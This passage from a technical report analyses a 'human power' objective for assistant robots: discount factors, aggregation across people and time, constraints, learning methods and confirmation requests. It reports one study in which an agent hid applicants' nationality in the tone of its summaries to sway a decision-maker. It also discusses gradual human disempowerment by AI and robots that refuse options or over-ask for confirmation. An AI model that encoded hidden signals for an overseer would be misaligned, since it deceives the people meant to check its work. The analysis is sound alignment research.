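Setting γ_r close to 0 would not turn the human-power robot into a MONA agent, because the foresight in its reward would come from its own predictions of which goals people can attain, not from an overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues found that a related shortcut fails. When they based approval on the simulated results of a fixed decision-maker's loan choices, the agent learned to hide applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the decision-maker responded to it.

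A closer equivalent would combine people's present power with an overseer's estimate of how each action affects their later power. The overseer would have to decide how much weight to give later power, so setting the robot's own discount factor to 0 would not remove the moral question.

### Slow disempowerment

The main danger of a short horizon is that a robot may accept a long series of small losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover. Economies and states currently serve human interests partly because they need human work. As AI systems replace that work, companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

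A simple model shows how a discounting robot could contribute. Suppose that every year the robot can take over another task from people. Doing so gives each person half a bit more power that year but reduces their power by 0.02 bits in every year after that. With η = ξ = 1, a fully maximising robot takes over the task if its half-life is shorter than about 15 years, regardless of what it expects to do later. It makes the same choice every year, so after a century people have lost 2 bits, or three quarters of their options, not counting the temporary half bit.

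At Nordhaus's rate, the robot would refuse. But if each task permanently reduces human power by only 0.005 bits, it would accept, and people would lose the same 2 bits over four centuries. At Stern's rate, it would refuse in both cases. Preventing slow disempowerment therefore doesn't always require a discount rate near zero, but the smaller the yearly loss, the lower the rate has to be.

The likelihood of such a decline is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, people might keep or regain much of their influence. A designer can represent this doubt in the world model as a probability that the decline stops. Lowering γ_r instead would also reduce the weight of every other later loss.

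A long horizon helps only if the robot can detect the decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people stay wealthy, perhaps through a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. If the set of possible goals consists mostly of things people can buy, their measured power could rise throughout. Unless the set also includes goals such as changing a law or redirecting an industry, even a robot with γ_r = 1 would count the whole process as an improvement.

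## Limiting trades between present and later power

To protect people from later losses and also limit what they sacrifice now, a designer has to change something besides γ_r. The simplest candidate is η, which sets how steeply the penalty 2^(−ηP) rises as power falls.

### How far η limits a sacrifice

In the investment example, a person with 3 bits of power drops to 2 bits for T steps and then has 4 bits forever. For any η, the robot accepts this if

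2^(−2η)(1 − γ_r^T) + 2^(−4η)γ_r^T < 2^(−3η)

which simplifies to

γ_r^T > 2^η / (2^η + 1)

The period of gain must carry more than 2^η times the weight of the period of loss. This factor is 2 when η = 1 and 4 when η = 2. As η approaches 0, the factor approaches 1, and the robot behaves as if it simply added up bits.

The same algebra gives γ_r^T < 1/(2^η + 1) for spending down (4 bits, then 2) and γ_r^T < 1/(1 + 2^η + 4^η + 8^η) for the collapse (4 bits, then 0). The table shows all three trades at γ_r = 0.99. None of these figures is in the papers.

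| η | Accepts the investment for | Accepts spending down after | Accepts the collapse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | up to 68 steps | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| 1 | up to 40 steps | 110 steps | 270 steps |
| 2 | up to 22 steps | 161 steps | 443 steps |
| 3 | up to 11 steps | 219 steps | 634 steps |

A larger η therefore shortens the sacrifices people make for the future and delays the point at which the robot sacrifices the future. With η = 1, ruling out the collapse for 100 years required accepting investments of up to 15 years. With η = 2, the same protection requires a γ_r of only about 0.999878 per day, which limits investments to five years.

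The drawback is that the robot refuses some sacrifices that most people would gladly make. If γ_r = 0.99 and building the bridge by the river takes about 30 daily steps, a robot with η = 1 builds it, but one with η = 2 keeps rowing forever, even though the bridge would double everybody's options after a month.

η also affects choices that involve no trade over time. If ρ = 1, the same penalty curve determines how the robot treats uncertainty about a single moment. An even chance of 1 bit or 3 bits is as good as a certain 1.68 bits when η = 1, but only as good as 1.46 bits when η = 2. A larger η also makes the soft choice rule less soft, because one extra bit of power forever raises L by η bits. At β_r = 5, the robot favours that extra bit by 32 to 1 when η = 1 and by 1,024 to 1 when η = 2. A designer who doubles η would have to halve β_r to keep these odds the same.

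### Two thresholds for η

Heitzig and Potham ask for η > 1 in the 2025 paper but only for η > 0 in the 2026 paper. The penalty has the same form in both, but the conditions differ because they measure unevenness on a different scale in each paper. Let D be the sum inside P, 2^(−ξI) added over all people, which measures disempowerment. The penalty 2^(−ηP) then equals D^η.

In the 2025 paper, the robot is meant to dislike fluctuations in D. This requires D^η to be convex, so η must be above 1. In the 2026 paper, it is meant to dislike fluctuations in P, which is measured in bits. The conversion from bits to D is already exponential, so any positive η is enough.

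The stricter condition matches an example in the 2025 paper that compares two courses for two people at two moments. In the first, one person has 1 bit of power and the other has 2, and then they swap. In the second, both have 1 bit and then both have 2. Heitzig and Potham think the robot should generally prefer the first course because power is more even over time. The table gives the penalties calculated from their formula with ξ = 1 and no discounting.

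| | D at each moment | Average P | Penalty, η = 0.5 | Penalty, η = 1 | Penalty, η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They swap | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.415 | 1.732 | 1.5 | 1.457 |
| Both rise | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.5 | 1.467 |

The second course has the higher average P, so a mild aversion to unevenness in bits doesn't outweigh that advantage. The two courses tie at η = 1, and the robot prefers the swap only when η is above 1. Heitzig and Potham use η = 1.1 in their simulation, which satisfies the condition but barely limits sacrifices. At γ_r = 0.99, this value reduces the longest acceptable investment from 40 steps to 38.

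### Combining people first or time first

In this example, neither person gains from the swap that the robot prefers. With or without it, each person has 1 bit of power at one moment and 2 bits at the other. The robot prefers the swap only because it combines the two people's power at each moment before adding up over time.

Under the alternative order in the 2026 appendix by Heitzig and Potham, the robot first calculates each person's lifetime power from now on,

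L_h(s_t) = −log2 E (Σ γ_rh^(u−t) 2^(−ηI_h(s_u)))^ρ

and then combines people as it does for P:

L′ = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξL_h)

The discount factor γ_rh is the one the robot uses for person h's future power. Without discounting, each person's lifetime power is the same in both courses, so the time-first robot is indifferent between them. Any discounting makes it prefer the swap, because one person gets their better moment earlier and the other loses nothing.

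The people-first order can make both people worse off over their lives. Suppose that the two people in the example take turns at having 1 bit and 1.8 bits, instead of 1 and 2. Each of them now has less power over the two moments than if both had 1 bit and then 2. With η = 2, the people-first robot still prefers taking turns, with a penalty of 1.24 against 1.25, because this avoids a moment when both are weak. At η = 1.1 the robot would accept a reduction only from 2 bits to about 1.98, and at η = 1 it would accept none. So raising η to limit sacrifices also makes this problem worse.

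Besides step-by-step rewards and precedent in economics, Heitzig and Potham give two other reasons for aggregating power across people before aggregating it over time. Designers can use P to reason about the balance of power between generations, and between humanity and AI systems. They can also use it in a constraint on the robot's behaviour.

The balance of power seems the most important of these reasons. If everybody is weak at the same time, there may be nobody left who can correct an AI system. But this would reduce people's power later, which a good world model would already predict. The extra penalty on shared weakness is therefore useful mainly as a safeguard against a world model that fails to predict these effects.

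A step-by-step reward is an advantage of the people-first order only in some cases. If ξ = ρ = 1 and everyone has the same discount factor, the time-first order also gives a reward for each step, namely minus the sum of 2^(−ηI) over people. This fails for larger ξ. Suppose ξ = 2, and a coin toss decides which of two people has a total lifetime penalty of 1 and which has 3. Before the toss, each person's expected penalty is 2, so the robot's total is 2² + 2² = 8. After the toss, the total is 1² + 3² = 10, so the robot would prefer to toss again.

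### What moments leave out

Philosophers have discussed the same choice of order for wellbeing. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls the people-first order the "snapshot approach" and argues against it with two imaginary countries. In both, exactly two people are alive at any time and everyone has the same constant wellbeing, but in one country people live twice as long. Snapshots of the two countries are the same at every moment, so the snapshot approach must rank the countries equally, although longer lives seem better.

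This objection is weaker for power than for wellbeing, because power depends on what people can attain later. Someone who will die next week has fewer attainable goals than someone with decades left, so their power is already lower today. Broome considers a similar defence for health, which counts a person's life expectancy as part of their health at each moment. He doubts this can be justified, because he regards the length of a life as a feature of the whole life, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. For the robot, the defence also depends on γ_h. With daily steps and γ_h = 0.99, a goal certain to be attained a year from now has a capability of less than 0.03, so life expectancy beyond a year hardly affects a person's power.

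Aggregating over time first doesn't by itself make the robot value longer lives. In an example that is not in the papers, there are two possible people and two periods, with one person alive at a time. The living person has 2 bits of power and the other has 0. With η = 1 and no discounting, one person living through both periods gives lifetime penalties of 0.5 and 2, while two shorter lives give 1.25 each. The totals are equal at ξ = 1. At ξ = 2, the robot prefers the two shorter lives, with a total penalty of 3.125 rather than 4.25, because it counts the person who never lived as having spent a lifetime without power. A designer who wants the robot to value longer lives would therefore need to change both the order of aggregation and the formula for combining moments within a life.

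The better argument for time-first is Broome's principle of personal good, which says that the value of an outcome depends only on how good it is for each person. The turn-taking example violates this principle if power is what is good for people. Broome's chapter *Separability of Lives* defends the principle and considers its conflict with discounting for time. If two people have identical lives fifty years apart, each life is equally good for the person who lives it, but a discounted sum gives the later life less weight. Time-first with discounting therefore follows the principle only partly.

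### A discount factor for each person

The time-first formula allows separate discount factors, which can make the robot's plans inconsistent over time. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that wants both to play and to work. Each step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.0 in total, always playing is worth 1.0, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which has the lowest value of the three.

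Pitis proves that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If individuals' discount factors can differ, no general method of combining their preferences can follow the axioms of expected utility, remain consistent over time and be indifferent whenever all the individuals are. The problem disappears if all the discount factors are equal. Otherwise, the agent can stay consistent by storing one extra number for each objective, so that its rewards depend on past events.

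In the robot's case, suppose one person's discount factor reflects a remaining life expectancy of 50 years and another's reflects 10 years. Today, the robot gives their power ten years from now weights of about 0.82 and 0.37. If it restarts its calculation at that date, both weights are 1. It may therefore plan today to help the first person in ten years, but help the second when the time comes.

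Whether this is a mistake depends on why the discount factors differ. If the second person's lower factor represents the risk of dying, and that person is still alive after ten years, then restoring their full weight is reasonable, because the original plan should not have given them less weight in a future where they survive. A designer can avoid this problem by putting the risk of death into the world model and using one discount factor for everybody. Any remaining difference would mean that one person's future matters less than another's for reasons other than survival, which would be hard to justify.

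### Constraints on long-term power

The robot could also pursue a different objective and treat human power as a limit on what it may do. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could assist its current principal, the person it works for, by learning what that person wants, but take only actions that don't reduce aggregate human power in the long run. Under their rule, an action is permissible in state s if

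E(−2^(−L(s′))) ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

where s′ is the next state. With ρ = 1, the left side is the expected value V(s′). The right side is the value of keeping aggregate power at its present level forever.

The rule permits the same investments that a maximising robot would accept. If a person has 3 bits now and γ_r = 0.99, the right side is −12.5. A drop to 2 bits for 40 steps, followed by 4 bits forever, has a value of −12.46 and passes. With 41 steps the value is −12.58, and the action fails. The rule also permits the collapse if it is at least 270 steps away. These figures and the results about the rule below are this report's own derivations. The rule can't limit trades over time more strictly than the objective does, because it uses the same exchange rate between present and later power. It does change the robot's motive, because a maximising robot seeks out sacrifices that raise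 long-term value, while a robot under this rule imposes one only if its other objective gives it a reason to.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a simpler rule, that L must never decrease, and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. With ρ = 1, the two rules are closer than they look. Multiplying both sides of the permissibility condition by 1 − γ_r and rearranging gives

E V(s′) ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) + γ_r E V(s′)

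By the Bellman equation, the right side equals V(s) for a robot that takes this action. An action is therefore permissible exactly when the expected value doesn't fall at the next step. If the robot can predict the next state with certainty, this is equivalent to requiring that L not decrease.

The rules differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an action would give the person with 3 bits either 4 bits forever or, with some small probability, 0 bits forever. The permissibility rule allows the action if the probability of the permanent loss is at most 1/15, or about 6.7%. A rule that L must not decrease in any possible outcome forbids it. That rule may also forbid every other option, including doing nothing, because almost any option carries some risk of an accident that reduces people's power.

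The permissibility rule can also be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is about to permanently reduce the person's power from 3 bits to 2 whatever the robot does, no action is permissible. Ordinary mortality has the same effect. Suppose everybody in the world model has 3 bits, will die in 50 years and then counts as having 0 bits, and nobody else is born. With a mean horizon of 50 years, about 37% of the weight falls after their deaths. Even if the robot gives everyone unlimited power until they die, the average penalty per person is at least 0.37, compared with 0.125 for staying at 3 bits. The rule needs a world model in which new people replace those who die, and a fallback for when no action is permissible, such as choosing the action with the highest value.

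If the world model stops at some date, the rule becomes too weak instead, because its left side counts only the remaining steps while its right side still represents an endless future. Just before the end, with γ_r = 0.99 and η = 1, the rule would permit a loss of 6.64 bits. Persisting end states prevent this, as they do for the objective.

Another weakness is that the rule compares future power with present power, however low present power has become. Halfway through an investment, the person has 2 bits, and leaving them at 2 bits forever is now permissible. If the robot expects at the start to abandon the investment, the first step fails the test. But if its principal's wishes change later, the rule doesn't require the robot to deliver the promised gain. Heitzig and Potham also mention requiring that L never fall below its starting level, L(s₀). This would prevent the robot from abandoning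 the investment, but would still let it take back any later gains above that level.

The designer can limit sacrifices more strictly than the exchange rate in L does by constraining P directly. A rule that P must never fall below its present level would prevent the investment at any γ_r, but it would also prevent even a single day's work on the bridge. A more practical rule would limit duration, for example by allowing the robot to keep P below its starting level for at most 60 days in any year. The world model would record recent days below that level as part of the state and remove actions that would exceed the limit. If the limit counted only consecutive days, the robot could restore people's power for one day and then lower it again.

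Even this limit would not protect every person, since P can rise while one person loses their last remaining choice. The designer could apply the limit to each person's I instead, but then one person's unavoidable loss could block an action that helps everyone else.

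## Computing the value and choosing actions by it

Even if a designer limits trades over time, the robot still needs V to choose among the remaining actions. If the world is small and no state can recur, the robot can calculate V exactly by working backwards from the final states.

### Working backwards

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham give nine equations for this. The robot goes through the states from last to first, and in each one it takes these steps:

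1. For each person, goal and action, it calculates how likely the action is to lead to the goal from that person's point of view. It uses the person's expectations about other people and assumes that the robot takes the worst action it hasn't ruled out.
2. It derives the person's policy, a mixture of habit and of choosing more promising actions more often.
3. It averages the chances from step 1 over this policy and keeps the result for use in earlier states.
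4. It scores each of its own actions by the expected V of the next state, multiplied by γ_r.
5. It turns these scores into its own policy with the soft choice rule.
6. It calculates each person's capability C for each goal, now using the policy it will really follow.
7. It combines the capabilities into individual power, present aggregate power and the reward −2^(−ηP).
8. It adds the average score of its actions to this reward, which gives V for the state.

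Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the robot's plans, so the robot can finish them first and doesn't have to solve for what everyone expects of everyone else. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham take the model of human behaviour as given, which leaves steps 4 to 8. The robot chooses its policy in a state before it calculates people's power there, so it gives no weight to following an order that someone has just given.

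This example is not from the papers. A robot can open a door or leave it shut. One step later, a person goes to one of four rooms, two of which are behind the door, and the episode ends. If the right room is accessible, the person picks it 90% of the time. Only the rooms count as goals, and the parameters are γ_r = γ_h = 0.99, ζ = 2, η = ξ = 1 and β_r = 5.

| State | Capability | Power (bits) | Penalty | V |
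|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a room | 1 for that room | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Door open | 0.891 for four rooms | 1.67 | 0.315 | −1.305 |
| Door shut | 0.891 for two rooms | 0.67 | 0.630 | −1.620 |
| Start | 0.882 for two rooms, 0.659 for two | 1.28 | 0.413 | −1.783 |

The robot favours opening the door by (1.620/1.305)^5, or about 3 to 1, so it opens the door 75% of the time. This lowers the capability of the rooms behind the door at the start. If the robot always opened the door, the person would start with 1.64 bits. Soft maximisation can therefore reduce human power directly, because people can't rely on a robot that sometimes chooses badly.

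The first row uses the 2026 definition of capability. The 2025 equation averages over next states, which a final state doesn't have. However, the examples in that paper also give people 0 bits in final states.

The method soon becomes too slow. With ten people and four actions each, every state has over a million combinations of human actions for each action of the robot. The number of goals adds to the work, but Heitzig and Potham offer a shortcut for worlds in which each state can be reached in only one way. If every state is a possible goal and people pursue distant goals one step at a time, then

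2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states and Pr(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ when the person aims for it. With the door open, this gives 4.18, which is the 3.18 from the four rooms plus 1 for the goal of being where the person already is. The robot no longer needs a separate calculation for each goal.

### Learning the value in larger worlds

If people can return to where they started, there may be no last state from which to begin the computation. For large worlds, with or without such cycles, Heitzig and Potham propose learning the quantities from simulated experience in two phases.

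In the first phase, the robot learns how people behave. It simulates a person pursuing one goal at a time, with some random exploration, while the simulated robot increasingly takes whichever action is worst for that goal. The robot uses these simulations to estimate the chances in step 1, then derives the person's policy from those estimates.

In the second phase, the human policies stay fixed. The robot simulates everyone acting in the world, draws new goals for people at regular intervals, and updates its estimates of capability, power and V together. After each simulated step, it moves the estimated capability for a goal towards γ_h times the estimate for the next state, or towards 1 if the person has just reached the goal. To estimate the sum over goals, it multiplies C^ζ for a randomly drawn goal by the number of goals.

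Random errors in this sum don't cancel in the reward. If the true sum for one person is 2 and the robot's estimates are 1 and 3 equally often, the average penalty with η = ξ = 1 is 0.67 instead of 0.5. (This calculation and the others in this part are added here.)

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge if the person's policy changes more slowly than the estimates behind it. They are less sure about the second phase. In ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed rewards, each full update shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most the discount factor times its previous size, so the starting estimates eventually stop mattering. Here the rewards depend on the robot's policy, so an error in its action values also changes the rewards from which it learns them. If this feedback makes the error grow, the estimates may never converge.

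The soft choice rule helps because small errors in the penalties change its choice probabilities only slightly. Suppose two actions have penalties of 100 and 101, and an error swaps them. With β_r = 5, the probability of choosing the first action falls from 51% to 49%. A fully maximising robot would switch from always choosing that action to never choosing it.

The supplement also describes a version with neural networks, in which the update assumes that the robot will take the best action at the next step instead of averaging over its soft policy. In the door example, this would give V = −1.70 at the start instead of −1.78, because the update would ignore the chance that the robot leaves the door shut.

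Even perfect learning may not give a unique answer. Heitzig and Potham show with a two-state example that the equations for human behaviour can have up to three solutions in a world with cycles. The same happens in a variant constructed for this report. At every step, a person can either give up for good or try for a goal with a 5% chance of success. With γ_h = 0.99 and β_h = 6.5 (β_h measures how reliably the person picks the better action), their capability for the goal can be 13%, 37% or 75%. All three values satisfy the equations because the person's choice now depends on what they are likely to do later. If they are likely to give up later, trying now is worth little, so they are likely to give up now too. This β_h is within the range of 3 to 7 that Heitzig and Potham suggest for people who err between 0.1% and 5% of the time.

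One approach is to start at β_h = 0, where there is only one solution, and follow it continuously as β_h rises to the intended value. However, the path of solutions can turn back before it reaches that value. Raising the discount factor gradually from 0 might work better, but it may have similar problems.

### Cutting the sum short

Another way to deal with cycles or a very long future is to stop the calculation after H steps. This leaves out a share γ_r^H of the total weight. With γ_r = 0.99 and the 459 steps given earlier, that share is 1%.

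The error in V can be larger than this share suggests. In their supplement, Heitzig and Potham give this upper limit for it:

γ_r^H × M/(1 − γ_r) × (1 + 2β_r M / (ε_Q (1 − γ_r)²))

M is the largest possible penalty at one step, and ε_Q is a small constant added to the robot's action scores to keep its choice rule from reacting too sharply. If the second term in the last bracket dominates, the limit grows with 1/(1 − γ_r)³.

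The first part, M/(1 − γ_r), covers the missing penalties. The rest is there because wrong values near the cut-off also change what the robot does before it. An error in the action scores can be as large as M/(1 − γ_r), and the choice rule turns it into a change of policy. Each change of policy can cost up to M/(1 − γ_r) in later value, and the robot may make such changes at every step, which contributes the third factor of 1/(1 − γ_r). (Heitzig and Potham state the limit without a derivation, so this explanation is a reconstruction.)

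The cube matters less than it seems to, because γ_r^H falls exponentially as H grows. With one person, β_r = 5, M = ε_Q = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total, takes 1,604 steps instead of 459. At γ_r = 0.999, the same relative accuracy takes about 20,700 steps instead of 4,603.

The limit seems to omit a source of error, since it contains γ_r but not γ_h. Cutting the world off after H steps also removes goals that people would have attained later. For example, a robot with γ_r = 0.9 might look 150 steps ahead, after which the remaining weight is less than one part in a million. Suppose a person with γ_h = 0.999 has already attained one goal and can attain any of eight others for certain in 200 steps. Their power today is 2.67 bits, but the robot calculates 0. The designer therefore has to make H large enough for both discount factors.

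A cut-off can also select one of several solutions without the designer noticing. In the example of the person who may give up, calculating backwards from any distant date gives a capability of about 13% if the calculation assumes that success is impossible after that date, and about 75% if it assumes that success is certain at that date.

### The soft choice rule and the distant future

Once the robot has the values, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

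(expected penalty from the next state on)^(−β_r)

where the penalty is −V, or 2^(−L). Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite so that the robot explores, and because their measure may miss something important that full maximisation would then damage.

The robot's chance of taking the best action depends on how many other actions are available, as well as on how good they are. A robot with β_r = 5 is 32 times as likely to take an action as an alternative whose L is one bit lower. But if there are a hundred such alternatives, it takes the better action only 24% of the time, by this report's own calculation. A designer who splits one bad action into many variants therefore makes the robot more likely to do something bad.

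Heitzig and Potham claim that the rule also discourages disempowerment in the far future. This fails if penalties build up before the loss, but it holds for a uniform loss of capability. If all capabilities are half as large at every moment, then with ζ = 2 and η = ξ = 1 every penalty becomes four times as large, and the odds stay the same.

Protection against a loss of power weakens the longer the loss is delayed. With γ_r = 0.99, keeping 3 bits forever has a total penalty of 12.5, while keeping 3 bits for n steps and then having 0 bits forever has a total penalty of 12.5 × (1 + 7γ_r^n). The odds of choosing the first course over the second are therefore (1 + 7γ_r^n)^β_r, which approach even odds as n grows.

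| Steps until the loss | Chance of the worse action, β_r = 5 | β_r needed to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 3.5% | 6.9 |
| 300 | 19% | 16 |
| 500 | 44% | 102 |

Even the 0.2% chance at 100 steps is dangerous if the robot faces such a choice often. After about 400 independent choices, it would more likely than not have chosen wrongly at least once.

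A higher β_r makes the robot more reliable but also makes learning less stable. At β_r = 100, swapping penalties of 100 and 101 changes an action's probability from 73% to 27%. Raising γ_r to 0.999 reduces the 44% in the last row to 0.03%, but makes the robot less reliable about short, near-term losses.

Another rule in the 2025 supplement, which at first seems to solve the problem, divides the action scores by the difference between the best and worst scores before applying an exponential. Heitzig and Potham introduce it because the bound on the truncation error then grows only with 1/(1 − γ_r)², which lowers the 1,604 steps above to 1,077. With only two actions, the scaled scores always differ by 1, so a robot with β_r = 5 chooses the worse action 0.7% of the time, no matter how far away the loss is.

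But this protection disappears if a third, much worse action is available. If the robot could also reduce the person to 0 bits immediately, that action would set the scale, and the difference between the other two at n = 500 would shrink to 0.0066. The robot would then choose the delayed loss 49% of the time. With only two actions, the rule has the opposite fault, since it gives a trivial difference as much weight as a catastrophic one.

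### The gridworld experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the two-phase method in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. The person wants to reach a square behind a locked door but can't open it. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. It can fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The experiment used γ_r = γ_h = 0.99, ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5. The robot stored its estimates in tables, not neural networks, and the simulated person received extra rewards for moving closer to the goal while learning. The robot also received an exploration bonus that started at 50 and shrank during training. Its starting value is large compared with the penalty based on human power, which is at most 1 per step when the person has at least 0 bits of power.

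In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and clear the path. The method can therefore find a sequence of helpful steps without knowing the person's goal. Five successes don't establish high reliability, since a method that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham report no comparison across values of γ_r, so the experiment doesn't show how far-sighted the robot has to be to fetch the key. A robot with a low γ_r might also fetch it, because the person's present power already includes cells they will be able to reach once the door is open. The task also doesn't require a sacrifice, since the person loses little while the robot fetches the key. An experiment on trade-offs between present and future power would need a task like the bridge, where the robot first has to reduce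 people's power, and would have to vary γ_r and η.

### Horizons in trained assistants

Researchers have trained other assistants to increase human empowerment, mostly over much shorter periods than long-term human power would require. Yang and colleagues, who studied harm to bystanders, used two time parameters, a horizon H and a discount factor. Their assistant's reward at each step measures how much the user's next H actions influence the state H steps later. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards until the episode ends.

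The discount factor corresponds to γ_r. H plays a role similar to γ_h, but it is a sharp limit. With H = 10, a room 15 steps away adds nothing to the user's present empowerment, whereas with γ_h = 0.99 it would have a capability of 0.86.

Yang and colleagues took the H-step measure from earlier work, including a 2024 method by Vivek Myers and colleagues for assisting people without inferring their goals. Heitzig and Potham describe that method as using a discounted version of channel capacity. They say that because this measure ignores human mistakes, an assistant using it would obey an order at once where their own robot would ask for confirmation.

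In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a large language model that suggests code. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To prepare the training data, they cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

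The horizon is therefore the next decision point, and the rule that finds it has no discount factor. With a threshold of 1/8, for example, the assistant would write 19 tokens (short pieces of text) if each had a probability of 90%, but only two if each had a probability of 50%. (These figures are calculated from the rule.)

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues provide evidence that an empowerment objective can produce a useful assistant. But over a few lines of code, the assistant hardly has to weigh power now against power later. An assistant that wrote everything for a programmer until they forgot how to code would reduce their power over years, and a horizon that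 ends at the next decision leaves out that loss.

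## What a far-sighted robot does about errors, self-harm and being switched off

A longer horizon makes the robot take slow losses into account, but also makes it more reluctant to let people make choices they can't reverse. Heitzig and Potham work through several small cases in which using an option would leave a person with fewer options afterwards. In each case, γ_r affects how strongly that later loss counts against giving the person the option.

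### Asking for confirmation

Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but picks the wrong one with probability ε at each step. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot first commits to a number k. It then acts only after the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If any confirmation is missing, the procedure starts again.

The robot does the wrong thing only if the person makes the same mistake k times in a row. With ε = 10%, that eventually happens in 10% of cases without confirmation, 1.2% with one confirmation and 0.14% with two. But every confirmation takes time and gives the person another chance to reject an order they meant.

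For γ_h = 0.99 and γ_r = 0, Heitzig and Potham conclude in their 2025 paper that the robot asks back twice, and in their 2026 paper that it asks back once. They discount the delay differently in the two papers. If n rounds fail and the next succeeds, they multiply the probability of success by γ_h^(kn) in 2025, which leaves out the time taken by the successful round. In 2026 they use γ_h^(k(n+1)), which includes it. The table gives the person's capability to get what they want under each formula.

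| Confirmations | 2025 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The 2026 answer seems right for both papers. The 2025 definition of capability leaves only the last step undiscounted, not the whole last round. Applying that definition consistently would divide every figure in the right-hand column by 0.99, so one confirmation would still be best.

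The number of requests also depends on the person. With ε = 10%, the 2026 formula makes the robot ask at all only if γ_h is above about 0.936, and ask twice only above about 0.9935. More mistakes don't always lead to more requests. At γ_h = 0.99, the robot asks for no confirmation if ε is 1%, one if it is 10%, two if it is 30% and only one if it is 48%, because someone who errs that often will frequently fail to confirm a correct order. (Heitzig and Potham describe this pattern; the figures are calculated from their formula.)

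All of this assumes that the robot cares only about power at the start of the procedure. Heitzig and Potham say that a larger γ_r adds requests, because the person keeps the power to decide for as long as the robot delays, but they don't say how many. The next table, calculated for this reference, gives numbers for ε = 10% and γ_h = 0.99. It assumes that the robot fully maximises, that a round ends at the first missing confirmation, and that the person has 0 bits of power forever once the robot has acted (with ζ = 2 and η = ξ = 1).

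| γ_r | Confirmations | Average steps before the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 22 |

Ten confirmations are far more than the robot needs to catch mistakes. They also reduce the person's power at the start from 0.89 bits to 0.38, because a goal that takes longer to attain counts for less. The far-sighted robot accepts this reduction because the person then has some power for longer. Raising γ_r even closer to 1 adds no more requests, because the person's own impatience, γ_h, means that longer procedures would reduce their power too much.

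Soft maximisation weakens this incentive, as it did for the promise about a single order. With β_r = 5 and γ_r = 0.99, the robot favours ten confirmations over one by only about 1.2 to 1. It would also gain little from delaying an ordinary order if the person could give a new one as soon as the robot had finished, so the problem is most serious for final decisions.

### The coma pill

Some options are dangerous even if the person uses them correctly. One is the coma pill from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 supplement. Swallowing it permanently reduces the number of goals a person can attain from x to one. Having it adds v to x, where v is between 0 and 1 and measures how reliably the person could get into a coma if they wanted to. The robot can hand over the pill or take it back, and predicts that a person who has it will swallow it with probability p at each step.

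With ξη = 1 and a large x, the robot provides the pill only if

p < ((1 − γ_r)/γ_r) × v/x²

The extra option is of little benefit to someone who already has many, because it only lowers the penalty from 1/x to 1/(x + v), a difference of about v/x² per step. The coma raises the penalty to 1 permanently. For x = 100, the option is worth the risk only if p is below about v/10⁶ at γ_r = 0.99, or v/10⁴ at γ_r = 0.5. If a step is a day and v is close to 1, these limits are about 0.04% and 3.6% a year.

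Even the short-sighted robot would probably refuse if it applied the 2025 paper's assumption that every goal is equally likely. About one person in a hundred would then want to be in a coma at any given time, and would take the pill. This makes p about 1%, which is well above both limits. The robot would provide the pill only if γ_r were below about 0.01. (This combination of the two assumptions is not in the paper, which simply treats p as given.)

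Soft maximisation makes the limit less strict than it looks. Suppose p is 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit at γ_r = 0.99, and the robot has to decide once and for all. With β_r = 5, it would still provide the pill about 40% of the time. At p = 1%, the difference in value is so large that the robot would almost never provide it.

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality between people. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

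The obvious objection is that the robot is paternalistic. A person may have thought for years about ending their life, or may want to join a risky expedition, and the robot would refuse to help without considering their reasons. It doesn't know which goals a person has, so its calculation gives a settled wish no more weight than a passing one.

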